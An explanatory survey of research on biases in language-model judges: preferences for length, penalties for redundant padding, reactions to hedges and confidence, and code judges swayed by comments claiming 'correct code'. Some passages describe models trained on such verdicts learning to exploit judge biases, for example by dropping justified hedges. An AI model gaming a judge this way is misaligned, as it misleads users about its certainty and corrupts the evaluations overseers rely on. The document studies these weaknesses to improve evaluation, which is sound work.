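# Do language-model judges favor legible, confident and lengthy answers?

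## What is a language-model judge, and when is it biased?

A language-model judge is a large language model that compares or scores answers, usually those of other language models. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It became common from 2023 onward as a cheap substitute for human graders, and developers now use it to rank and train models and to monitor products. The main worry is bias, because a judge's verdict can shift with an answer's length, tone, layout or place in the prompt, even when none of these affects how good the answer is.

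### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2024) defines judging as ordinary text generation. The model receives the material to be evaluated and a context, usually a prompt template, and produces a score, a choice, a label or a sentence as its evaluation.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives a short example. A user asks an assistant how far it is from Paris. Assistant A replies that an artificial intelligence has no physical location, so it cannot answer. Assistant B replies, "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." The prompt tells the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, to explain its choice briefly, and to end with the letter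 of the better answer. Finally, it includes a misleading claim that 90% of people preferred B. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, chose A, explaining that B's reply implies a location the assistant does not have. It mentioned the 90% claim but did not follow it.

In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competing models, so ten models need 45 comparisons per question and a hundred need 4,950. Pointwise scores avoid that growth, but they may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to fluctuate more when the judge model changes. Either kind of prompt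 can include a reference answer for the judge to check against.

Some developers train a model specifically for judging, rather than only writing a prompt. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several such systems, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus. These are still language-model judges in the sense used here.

A reward model differs from a language-model judge, although Gu and colleagues count it among the roles a judge can play. It is typically a language model that developers have modified to output a single number instead of text, and they usually use it to score answers while training another model. Because a reward model takes one answer at a time, *JudgeBench* (2024) compares reward models with pairwise judges by having the reward model score each answer separately and treating the higher score as the verdict. A reward model cannot favor the first of two answers when it never receives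 them together, so some of the biases in this literature do not apply to it.

Decision models, which are newer, return a probability for each allowed verdict in a single pass and write no text, so they give no explanation. Most are language models fine-tuned for the purpose. Perplexity Decider, for instance, is the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a decision component in place of its text output. Lukassen and colleagues found that at the median a language-model judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much as a decision model and takes six times as long.

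### Where developers use judges, and why

Language-model judges are most visible in benchmarks. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, uses GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 two-turn questions. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) says that Arena-Hard takes 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two anonymous models, and uses GPT-4 to compare each model's output with a fixed baseline answer from another version of GPT-4.

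In training, a judge can supply the reward or preference labels from which another model learns, so that model can exploit any bias in the judge. Judges also run in production, where a company may want to grade far more output than its staff could read. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) draw their examples in *LLJ Cards* from text summarization, safety work and data labeling. They ask anyone who reports results from a judge to disclose whether the judge serves a live product or an academic study.

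Cost and speed explain much of the uptake of language-model judges. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 pairwise verdicts and took three to six seconds each, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe human evaluation as exceptionally slow and costly. Judges must also give reasonable verdicts to be useful, and Chehbouni and colleagues attribute their uptake largely to their agreement with human judgments.

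Early evidence for that agreement came from the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader on 85% of comparisons, while two human graders agreed with each other on 81%. Random choices would agree on 50%.

These figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 twice on each pair, with the answers in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. The 85% therefore excludes the cases in which the order of the answers decided the verdict. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a human 66% of the time, compared with 63% between two humans and 33% by chance, so it still did about as well as a second person would have. But agreement only measures how well GPT-4 matches human preferences, and people may share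 some of a judge's weaknesses. In a separate test on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could make this mistake even on a problem that it solved when asked separately.

### What counts as bias

Calling a verdict biased assumes some view of what the judge ought to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues use a distinction from measurement theory, a field that grew out of the quantitative social sciences. It separates the concept an evaluator has defined (the construct), such as the quality of a summary, from the indicator that scores particular cases and from the scores themselves. A judge is an indicator, and it ought to measure the construct.

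A judge is biased when its verdict changes but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Suppose a judge is meant to measure correctness, and someone adds three redundant sentences to an incorrect answer. The answer is still just as incorrect, so a judge that now favors it has responded to a surface cue. The usual surface cues are length, tone, formatting and order.

Whether a feature is a surface cue depends on the construct, though, and evaluators do not always settle this clearly. An angry tone has no bearing on whether a sum is right. It arguably does bear on whether a reply would help an anxious customer. Even the Paris prompt contains a tension of this kind, since it asks for depth and level of detail and also forbids the judge to consider length, when more detail normally takes more words. (Whether the construct is the right one in the first place is a question of validity, and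 a judge without any of these biases could still fail on that count.)

Language models do not always give the same output to the same input, so a judge's verdict can change even when the answers stay the same. If a verdict changes after someone pads an answer, this variation may be part of the reason.

### Observing verdicts and editing answers

One way to look for bias is to collect a judge's verdicts on existing answers and see what the winners have in common. But the features of real answers are correlated. If the longer answer wins 65% of comparisons, the judge may be responding to length, or the longer answers may contain more of what the users wanted. We can't tell which from the win rate alone.

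Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether judges favor their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favored certain other models, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the sample was small. They concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed. They added that a cleaner test would be hard to build because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

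The other way is to edit one feature of an answer and hold the rest fixed. Zheng and colleagues did this for length with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and placed the rephrased list before the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item one. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). Since the extra text added no information, a preference for it is hard to defend as a judgment of quality.

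Tests that use edited answers give stronger evidence about causes, but only if the edit changes only the cue. They provide little evidence about how often the cue occurs in ordinary use or how strongly it correlates with quality there, so we still need to study real answers.

### The CALM benchmark and its rerun

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), which applies the editing method to twelve biases without human graders. Each pairwise test starts with a question and two answers, one known to be better. The judge gives a verdict. A program then inserts a cue, such as a fake citation at the end of the worse answer, and the judge gives a second verdict. The cue doesn't change which answer is better, so the verdict should stay the same.

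Ye and colleagues determined which answer was better in two ways. For 500 mathematics and science questions, they had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo write both a better and a worse answer. Both reach the correct result, but the worse one is less clear and coherent. In one example, about the price of a pen, the good answer sets out the subtraction in plain sentences and the bad one concludes that "the pen's a dollar, dude". For another 439 questions, ranging from code to role play, they used the preferred response in public preference datasets as the better answer, which is a less reliable label.

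Ye and colleagues summarized the results with two rates, reported side by side. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the cue is added. The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge receives the original prompt a second time.

In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the twelve tests on newer judges and on eight decision models. (The other three concern a judge's own reasoning or its own answers, and decision models write neither.) They combined the two rates into one number, the excess:

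excess = (1 − robustness rate) − (1 − consistency rate) = consistency rate − robustness rate

Suppose a judge keeps 96% of its verdicts when the same prompt is repeated and 80% when the cue is present. With the cue, 20 verdicts in 100 changed, but 4 would have changed anyway, so the excess is 16 points. A more erratic judge keeps only 84% of its verdicts on repetition and also keeps 80% with the cue. Its robustness rate is the same, but its excess is only 4 points, so most of its apparent bias is noise.

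The median decision model looks steadier than the median 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests by the uncorrected robustness rate, but in only three by the excess. The uncorrected rate favors decision models because they almost never change a verdict by chance.

The excess tends to understate the cue's effect. There are only two possible verdicts, so when the cue and chance both flip a verdict, it returns to the original and no change is recorded. Call *q* the share of verdicts that the cue alone would flip and *r* the share that chance flips. If the two act independently, the excess equals *q*(1 − 2*r*). In the first example, *r* is 0.04 and the excess is 0.16, so *q* is about 0.174, and the true effect is slightly larger than 16 points. Lukassen and colleagues show that the excess cannot overstate the effect, provided that chance flips verdicts as often with the cue as without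 it. They report a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points. In one test, the edit breaks the reasoning of the better answer, so the judge should change its verdict, and keeping it counts as the error.

The rerun also changed which answer received the cues. CALM had padded only the worse answer, and its example of a fake citation is also in the worse answer. That placement catches a judge that rewards the cue, because the cue moves its verdicts toward the wrong answer, but it will mostly miss a judge that penalizes the cue. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 97 of 100 pairs and penalizes padding. Padding the worse answer can flip at most the three wrong verdicts, and it corrects them, so the judge looks robust, perhaps even improved. Padding the better answer instead puts the 97 correct verdicts at risk. Lukassen and colleagues therefore tried padding and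 citations on each answer in turn, as CALM had already done with emotional tone, and found that the 2026 judges do penalize padding.

CALM's released data always shows the better answer first, so a judge that favored the first position would have looked accurate. The rerun also corrects this problem, by putting the better answer first in half of the items. Each judge received 13,251 edited prompts and two copies of each of 972 original prompts, or 15,195 requests in all.

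The experiment used seven language-model judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were also used in CALM and represent the judges of 2024. The other five are models from 2026. The table shows their results on the original prompts, before any cue was added.

| Judge | Group | Picks the better answer, factual pairs | Picks the better answer, preference pairs | Repeats its verdict, preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
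| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 86% | 56% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 99% | 65% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | 94% | 76% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | 97% | 80% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 | 96% | 80% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 97% | 72% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 98% | 72% | 90.7% |

Judge errors probably don't explain all of the lower scores on the preference pairs. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones, and one of their examples supports this. The prompt asks the model to "write a brief sentence", but the preferred response works through four numbered steps to produce one about a cat jumping on a table. Doubtful labels don't affect the robustness rate, which compares a judge only with itself, but they weaken any claim that the answer with the cue was the better one.

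A more serious limit is that GPT-4-Turbo, which rewrote the answers, may have changed more than the intended feature. This matters most for emotional tone, because the two factual answers differ in clarity and coherence, and an angry or fearful rewrite can damage both. Some of these rewrites reverse nearly every judge's choice, while others reverse almost none. Where nearly every choice reverses, either the item is hard for any model or the rewrite altered the answer's quality along with its tone. Only human graders working on the same items could tell which. The citations pose a similar problem because they are all invented, some of them implausibly, so a judge may be right to discount them.

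All the items are public, so the newer judges' training data may include some of them. The seven judges also don't cover the full range of available models. They exclude Claude Opus 5.5, which the rerun uses as an example of a strong current model. Every test in the rerun is pairwise, so the results do not directly cover judges that score a single answer. Every item also comes with a reference verdict, which many real tasks lack. For example, when a judge rates whether an explanation would help a lay reader, its rating stands in for that reader's perception. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that tone and style may matter more in such cases than in their tests.

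## Do judges favor longer answers?

Early tests suggested that judges favored longer answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna-7B, a small open model, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts: a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a draw. It tended to choose the answer with more words, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

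Because one model wrote all the answers, the longer ones could not have won simply by coming from a stronger model. But Saito and colleagues pointed out that they might still have been better. A post about Hawaii that describes more places may well be a better travel post, and GPT-4 gave this kind of reason in the example they print, calling the winning answer "more detailed" and praising its "wider range of experiences". The result also covers only creative prompts. Saito and colleagues left out other categories because the answers varied too little in length and GPT-4 judged them poorly.

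One comparison of GPT-4 with people used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired conversations in which a person has marked the more helpful one. The people also tended to prefer the longer response. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did, but much less often when they preferred the shorter response, because it still tended to choose the longer one.

Saito and colleagues turned this gap into a measure of verbosity bias. It starts from a fairness condition called equal opportunity. If a person prefers answer *y*, the judge should be equally likely to prefer *y* whether *y* is the longer or the shorter of the two:

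P(judge prefers *y*, given that the human prefers *y* and *y* is longer) = P(judge prefers *y*, given that the human prefers *y* and *y* is shorter)

Larger values of the measure mean a greater departure from this condition. It came to 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

Errors in the human labels can produce such a gap even when the judge has no bias. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, people pick the better one 80% of the time, and the judge is always right. People then choose the longer response in 62% of pairs, and the judge agrees with 90% of those choices. They choose the shorter response in the other 38%, and the judge agrees with only 63% of those, because a larger share of them are mistakes. The gap is 27 points. HH-RLHF has only one human label per pair, so we can't tell how much of the measured gap comes from labeling errors. The comparison does show that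 GPT-4 leaned toward long responses more than the human labelers did, which matters if a judge replaces those labelers in training.

In the repetitive-list test by Zheng and colleagues, however, GPT-4 preferred the padded list in only 2 of 23 cases. So GPT-4 favored longer answers when a model had written them naturally, but rarely favored answers padded with repetition. Both results make sense if GPT-4 was responding to the content that usually comes with length.

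### Length and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the win rate (the share of comparisons that an answer or a model wins) into two components. Desirability concerns whether an answer is trustworthy, which includes its correctness, toxicity and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. In controlled experiments they found that length influences judges' preferences through information mass.

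A user might ask how to store tomatoes and get three replies. The first gives two correct tips. The second gives four correct tips and is twice as long. The third is as long as the second but gives only the first reply's two tips and then repeats them. All three are equally correct and harmless, so they have about the same desirability, but only the second has more information mass than the first. A judge that responds to information will prefer the second reply to the first but has no reason to prefer the third, while a judge that responds to word count will prefer both longer replies.

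The decomposition explains why length can matter to a judge, but whether information mass should count again depends on the construct. The CALM prompt asks for depth and detail, so two more useful tips are a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. A preference for information is easier to defend than a preference for words, but it can still be a bias, for example when the user asked for a single tip or the extra facts are irrelevant.

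A judge's reaction might also depend on why the answers differ in length. An experimenter can add redundant words, add information, remove content, or study unaltered answers whose lengths differ naturally.

### Conflicting results from the same judges

The results of four studies from 2026 appear to conflict. One found a strong preference for longer answers in some judges, while another found almost none in any of 21 judges. A third found that meaningless padding still sways judges, and the fourth found that the newest judges penalize padding. A difference in models can't explain the conflict between the first two, because the second study included all five judges from the first.

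*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the smaller study, uses 50 pairs in which one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The judge may choose either answer or declare a tie, and the pairs are designed so that a tie is correct. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the longer answer minus the share in which it chooses the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer in 30 pairs, the shorter in 10 and a tie in 10 would score +0.40.

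In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on existing, unedited answers from MT-Bench and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The largest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, which would account for only about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. For 17 of the 21 judges, the value was below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that evaluators no longer need to treat verbosity bias as a main concern when they use standard pairwise prompts. They caution that they tested only one prompt and that they switched off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

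The table shows both results for the five judges common to the two studies. The scales differ, but zero on each means no overall preference for either length.

| Judge | Net preference for the expanded answer | Correlation between natural length difference and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
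| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Fifty pairs are too few to settle the smaller figures in the first column. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. Unless it called about four-fifths of the pairs a tie, a judge with no preference could easily produce that score by chance. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for chance to be a good explanation. (One summary in the paper describes a preference for conciseness in all the models, which these figures contradict.)

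Those two high scores rest on the assumption that the expanded answer is no better than the original, but it is difficult to make an answer nearly three times as long without adding any detail. If some of the expansions contain new and relevant information, the judges may have been responding to information mass, and a tie would not always be the right verdict.

The second column is hard to interpret because it uses unedited answers, whose length varies along with their quality. If the better answers in MT-Bench tend to be longer, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. A judge that rewarded useful detail and penalized filler could show none. A correlation close to zero is therefore consistent with several kinds of judge, including some that react strongly to length in particular cases.

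These correlations are also closer to zero than one would expect. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, a true correlation of exactly zero would typically give a measured value of 0.01 or 0.02 in either direction by chance. The judges often agree, so their values would tend to move together, but 21 values this small are still surprising. One possible cause is a mistake in the calculation. The audit presents every pair in both orders, and if the calculation reversed the length difference for the second order but not the verdict, or the other way round, a real preference for longer answers would mostly cancel out. This is a conjecture, but until someone rules it out, the correlations are only weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared.

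Soumik also tested 25 further pairs in which the longer answer is complete and the shorter one is a mechanical truncation of it. All five judges preferred the complete answer, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. We learn little from this about Llama and the two Gemini models, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 1.00. We learn more about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which did not favor the expanded answers but did favor the complete ones, so they weren't simply choosing the shorter text. The test is probably easy, though, because a mechanical cut can leave an answer visibly unfinished. A judge that notices a broken ending may still miss an omission in an answer that reads smoothly.

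### Padding that adds no information

The other two studies added text designed to carry no new information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used the same generic, innocuous padding throughout. It tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often has some superficial appeal. The judges were four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model.

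The verbosity-bias score fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The smallest model's high score makes sense because it picked the better answer in only 46.3% of the original pairs, which is no better than guessing, and a judge that can't tell two answers apart is easier to sway with padding. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest of the MiniMax models, had the lowest correlation between natural length and verdicts of all 21 judges in the audit by Norman and colleagues, at 0.0004. A judge can thus show no relation between natural length and its verdicts and still react to meaningless padding.

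In the October 2026 rerun of CALM, Lukassen and colleagues used padding that GPT-4-Turbo had written separately for each answer. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to write relevant but redundant sentences, without adding new information or changing the style. In the question about the price of a pen, the padding lengthens the better answer from 41 words to 79. It includes phrases such as "interestingly enough" and the closing sentence "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1."

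For CALM's 500 mathematics and science questions, the table shows the excess (changed verdicts per 100 beyond those expected by chance) and the share of verdicts that favored the better answer.

| Judge | Excess, worse answer padded | Excess, better answer padded | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, worse answer padded | Accuracy, better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 86% | 72% | 95% |
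| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows verbosity bias. Padding the worse answer made the model 13 points more likely to choose it. Padding the better answer made the model 9 points more likely to choose that one, which improved its accuracy. Padding had little effect on GPT-4o in either test, consistent with its score of −0.04 on the expanded answers in Soumik's study.

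The five judges from 2026 do the opposite of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the better answer was padded with redundant sentences, they chose it less often, by 10 to 19 percentage points. All five meet the threshold for a bias, since the lowest of their confidence intervals starts at 7 points. GPT-6.1 Sol changed the most, choosing the better answer in 94% of the original pairs but 75% of the padded ones. If the rerun had padded only the worse answers, as CALM did, these judges would have appeared almost unbiased.

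Decision models vary more. Padding the better answer produced a bias in three of the eight, and the largest effect (an excess of 14) was in Liquid AI's D1. Cloudflare's Clef Flash still rewarded padding when the worse answer was padded, with an excess of 10.

Not all of these changed verdicts are clearly mistakes. The prompt GPT-4-Turbo used to write the original answers lists concise language as part of clarity, one of the qualities that the better answer has and the worse one lacks. Redundant sentences reduce that advantage. In the pen example, the judge has to choose between 79 words of formal restatement and 53 words of slang that reach the same result, and some readers would prefer the slang.

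The pattern of changed verdicts gives this objection some support. When padding the better answer changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed a second judge's verdict on the same prompt 46% of the time on average, compared with only 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. As with the emotional rewrites, the padding may have damaged some answers more than others, or the two answers may already have been close in quality.

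Even so, there are good reasons to call the overall effect a bias. The judges' prompt told them not to let length influence the evaluation. The padding repeated correct statements, and the competing answer was deliberately less clear and less coherent. Padding may have made a few answers worse than their competitors, but that is unlikely to account for all 19 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost. The instruction about length didn't prevent the penalty, and may have contributed to it if newer models respond by marking down anything that looks wordy. The rerun can't test this because every judge received the instruction.

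### Length and the judges of 2026

Many of the contradictions disappear once we distinguish answers that add information from those that only add words. GPT-4 preferred longer creative answers in 2023, when longer answers probably contained more content, but it did not favor lists lengthened only by repetition. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred complete answers to truncated ones but did not favor expanded answers. The newest judges mark down redundant text. The preference for length alone is clearest in weak or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini 2.5 models may share it, depending on what the expanded answers contained.

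The evidence therefore no longer supports a general rule that judges favor longer answers, but it doesn't support the opposite rule either. The rerun shows that five recent judges penalize redundancy. It doesn't show that they penalize length itself, because none of the longer answers was also more informative. None of the four studies from 2026 isolated that case. A judge might penalize an answer for repeating a point but still reward it for adding a new one, which would be sensible for many purposes.

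A penalty on redundancy can still do harm, because good explanations sometimes include deliberate repetition. A teacher may restate a result in simpler words, and a set of instructions may give the same safety warning at two steps. A judge that treats all repetition as filler could prefer a worse answer in such cases, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to leave the repetition out. Saito and colleagues warned in 2023 that biased judges might train models to write too much, but the risk with judges like the five from 2026 may be that models write too little.

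Correcting for the old bias toward long answers could compound the newer bias against redundant text. Suppose an evaluator subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every longer answer to offset a presumed preference for length. If the judge already penalizes redundant text, a wordy but correct answer is penalized twice. Statistical length control avoids a fixed penalty by estimating the effect of length from the data. Before correcting for length, an evaluator should find out whether the judge favors or penalizes it. This requires padding the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others, and ideally adding useful text in a third set.

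These results all come from pairwise judging, and length may affect the score of a single answer differently. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when rating faithfulness and coverage. The preference was strong only when GPT-4 graded one summary at a time.

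## Do judges favor confident and authoritative answers?

Many developers want language models to hedge uncertain answers with phrases such as "probably" or "I am not sure". If judges mark hedged answers down, they reward other models for presenting uncertain answers as certain. As with length, the evidence on hedges differs between judges that score one answer and judges that compare two.

### Hedges

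*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested five judges with a benchmark called EMBER. The benchmark uses the 20 hedges and 20 phrases of certainty (such as "very confidently") that language models write most often. GPT-4o worked these phrases into existing answers, and human annotators checked that the results read naturally.

One part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and one of these answers, and decides whether that answer is correct. The other part contains 823 pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct, and the judge has to pick it. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the results are averaged over the two. The added phrases don't change which answers are correct, so they shouldn't change the verdicts.

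The table shows how often each judge was right. The columns for single answers cover 844 correct answers from GPT-4.

| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single answer, phrase of certainty | Single answer, hedge | Pair, both plain | Pair, hedge in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
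| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-4o's acceptance rate for GPT-4's correct answers was 19 percentage points lower when they contained a hedge. For the Bing chatbot's answers, the drop was only 6.6 points. Only GPT-4 Turbo accepted more of GPT-4's answers with a hedge than without, and the difference was small. But when the judges chose between two answers, all five picked the correct one less often if it contained a hedge.

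GPT-4o rejected 88.6% of GPT-4's incorrect answers with a hedge and 82.1% without one. The same bias against hedges therefore made its judgments of incorrect answers more accurate.

Extra confidence didn't help an answer either. When only the correct answer in a pair contained a phrase of certainty, GPT-4o chose it 90.9% of the time, down from 93.3%. Most of the judges preferred a plain statement to an emphatic one, and an emphatic one to a hedged one. So "judges favor confidence" is not quite the right description of this result. They favored answers that made no comment on their own certainty. (Whether a judge notices a claim that is too strong for its evidence is a separate question.)

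Lee and colleagues also had people judge 100 of the single answers, with three annotators for each version. The annotators were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% with a phrase of certainty and 87.0% with a hedge. Over all 2,000 answers, hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points, weighting correct and incorrect answers by their numbers. The human test was small and could have missed a drop of a few points, but it would probably have detected a 10-point drop. It didn't include pairs, so it doesn't show which of two correct answers people would have chosen.

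One weakness of EMBER is that GPT-4o added hedges whether or not the original answer was uncertain, which made some answers odd. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character and the actor who plays him. A judge that marks this answer down may be reacting to the contradiction rather than the hedge.

### A penalty that disappeared

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested one judge, GPT-4o-mini, on short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). In a pilot of 80 answers based on five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the correct answers that were assertive but only 60% of those that were hedged.

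That large penalty comes from a small sample, 19 of 20 answers against 12 of 20. Datta and Baitalik read the errors and found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could plausibly have misread them. They then wrote simpler templates, added automatic checks and built a much larger benchmark of 5,120 answers. It has 320 questions in each of the four language varieties, and each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in an assertive and a hedged version.

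On this benchmark, the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in total, seven of them on a single question where the benchmark counts "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

This result doesn't refute EMBER. The pilot's judge had a reference answer for every question, and the questions were so easy that it was almost always right, so a hedge had little chance of changing its verdict. The hedges were also mild, such as "I think" and "probably". But the pilot shows that a penalty of 35 points can come largely from a few badly written templates, so we should be cautious about other large penalties on hedges until someone has read the hedged answers.

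The pairwise results were very different, as the table shows. The judge chose the more correct of two answers or declared a tie. Each row covers 1,280 pairs.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Assertive but incorrect, hedged but correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never preferred a confident wrong answer to a correct one. But when both answers were correct, it chose the more assertive one nearly every time, even though it had accepted both separately. It declared a tie for 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong, so it didn't avoid ties in general.

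One possible reason is that the reference answer is a short, direct statement, which the assertive answer resembles more than the hedged one does. Datta and Baitalik therefore describe the preference as specific to this task and protocol. The judge was asked which answer was more correct, so a tie was the right verdict, though one might defend the preference because a reader who wants a fact gets more from "Paris" than from "probably Paris".

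### Why breaking ties matters

A bias that only decides ties sounds harmless, but it can decide most of a benchmark if most comparisons are ties. Suppose model A answers 95% of questions correctly and hedges every answer, while model B answers 90% correctly and never hedges. If their errors are independent, the comparisons divide as follows:

- Both are correct: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%
- Only A is correct: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%
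- Only B is correct: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%
- Neither is correct: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

A judge that always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and the assertive answer when both are correct, will choose B in at least 90% of comparisons and A in about 9.5%, even though A is the more accurate model. The problem grows as models improve, because both answers are then correct more often.

The example is extreme, since few models hedge everything and real answers differ in more than their hedges. A test by Lee and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. They had Llama 3 70B compare the answers of a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither could be correct. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% after they added hedges to its answers. This drop of about 36 points compares with 16.5 points for the same judge on the EMBER pairs, where one answer was always wrong.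 The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it fits the idea that hedges count for more when correctness doesn't determine which answer is better.

In Datta and Baitalik's results, a correct answer that hedges almost never wins against an equally correct competitor, and hedging doesn't help an incorrect answer. A model trained with such verdicts as its reward could learn to stop hedging even when it has good reason for doubt.

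Neither study includes a judge from 2026. The newest models may treat hedges differently, just as they treat padding differently from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Claims of expertise and correctness

An answer can also include an explicit claim of authority. Computer code is useful for testing whether such claims sway a judge, because comments don't change what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages. They removed all comments and then added one cue at a time. The judge saw the task and a single program, reasoned step by step and decided whether the program was correct. It had no reference solution and could not run the code.

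The table shows how often two of the judges accepted Java programs. A judge that ignored the cues would have the same figures in every row.

| Cue | GPT-4o, correct programs accepted | GPT-4o, incorrect programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 36.7% | 61.7% | 15.2% |
| Comment "correct code" | 91.8% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 34.5% |
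| Comment crediting an expert | 87.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 80.1% | 32.7% | 52.2% | 11.5% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 59.8% | 21.5% | 43.2% | 13.7% |
| Random variable names | 84.8% | 44.2% | 70.8% | 25.0% |
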